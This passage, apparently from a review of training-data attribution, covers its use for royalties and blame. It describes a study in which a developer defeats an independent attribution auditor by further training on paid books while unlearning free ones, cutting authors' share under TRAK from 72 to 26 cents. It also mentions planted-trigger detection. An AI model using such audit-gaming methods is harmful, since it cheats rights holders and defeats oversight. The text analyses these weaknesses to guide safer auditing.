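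Zhang and colleagues describe how owners who report their own scores under a royalty contract can make the scores look steadier without changing the average. This gives the owners a more predictable income, and no contract with a fixed fee and a fixed royalty rate can deter it. The paper proposes having someone else compute the scores, such as the platform, an auditor or a rights society.

But even an independent auditor can't prevent manipulation by the developer. In *FU-AUTHOR*, Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on 20 books. They treated 15 as eligible for payment and five as free to use. For each generated character they tested, an independent auditor with the real data and the real model divided the payment equally among the 1,000 highest-ranked training examples. Without seeing any scores, the developer then trained the model further on the 15 eligible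 books while making it unlearn the five free ones.

With TRAK, this reduced the authors' share of each dollar from 72 cents to 26. With LoGra, an influence-function method that compresses gradients, the share fell to 60 cents. This is probably because both methods give higher scores to examples with large gradients. Further training shrinks the gradients of the authors' texts, and unlearning enlarges those of the free texts.

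Keating and colleagues argue that the model kept the value of the authors' work, because GPT-4o matched the model's passages to the right book 82% of the time, up from 67%. But the model lost some of that value, because its accuracy at predicting unseen text from the paid books fell from 68% to 48%. In a milder version of the attack, payments under TRAK fell to 47 cents and accuracy to 58%. The model had only 11 million parameters, and a larger one might respond differently. Normalising the gradients might weaken the attack, but it would discard their sizes, which payment depends on.

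### Wrong blame and false clearance

*Under the Influence* warns that a high score can come from a feature that only happens to occur often alongside the one being traced. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a drug, a hospital's correct leaflets about that drug may rank highly because they use the same terms. If the developer removes them, the model loses good advice and the hospital gets the blame.

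The opposite error is to clear a harmful source. If a thousand websites copy the same false claim, each publisher could cite its own copy's low score as evidence of innocence. Adding up the scores of near-copies would help, but the total would probably still be too low.

The accuracy required therefore depends on what someone does with the result:

| Use | What the score has to get right | Best evidence so far |
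|---|---|---|
| Choosing examples to rewrite | A selection clearly better than random | Gains in abstention in four models |
| Unlearning | The direction and size of the parameter change | Exact only in simple cases; often wrong for neural networks |
| Flagging outputs | Rare abnormal answers, with very few false alarms | Strong results on planted triggers |
| Finding the source dataset | The dataset that caused the behaviour | 96% accuracy at recognising one of five datasets |
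| Paying owners | The size of every share, despite attempts at manipulation | Precise enough for at most one of 22 catalogues |
| Blaming or clearing a source | The effect of one named source | No comparable test |

Mistakes are also easier to catch in some uses than in others. A developer who rewrites the wrong examples can retrain the model, see that its behaviour hasn't improved and try again before releasing it. Checking royalty payments directly would mean retraining the model without each catalogue in turn, and STIM's licence covers about 100,000 artists. A rights society could instead audit a random sample of catalogues by retraining the model without them several times, and pay royalties only if the attribution scores predicted the results.
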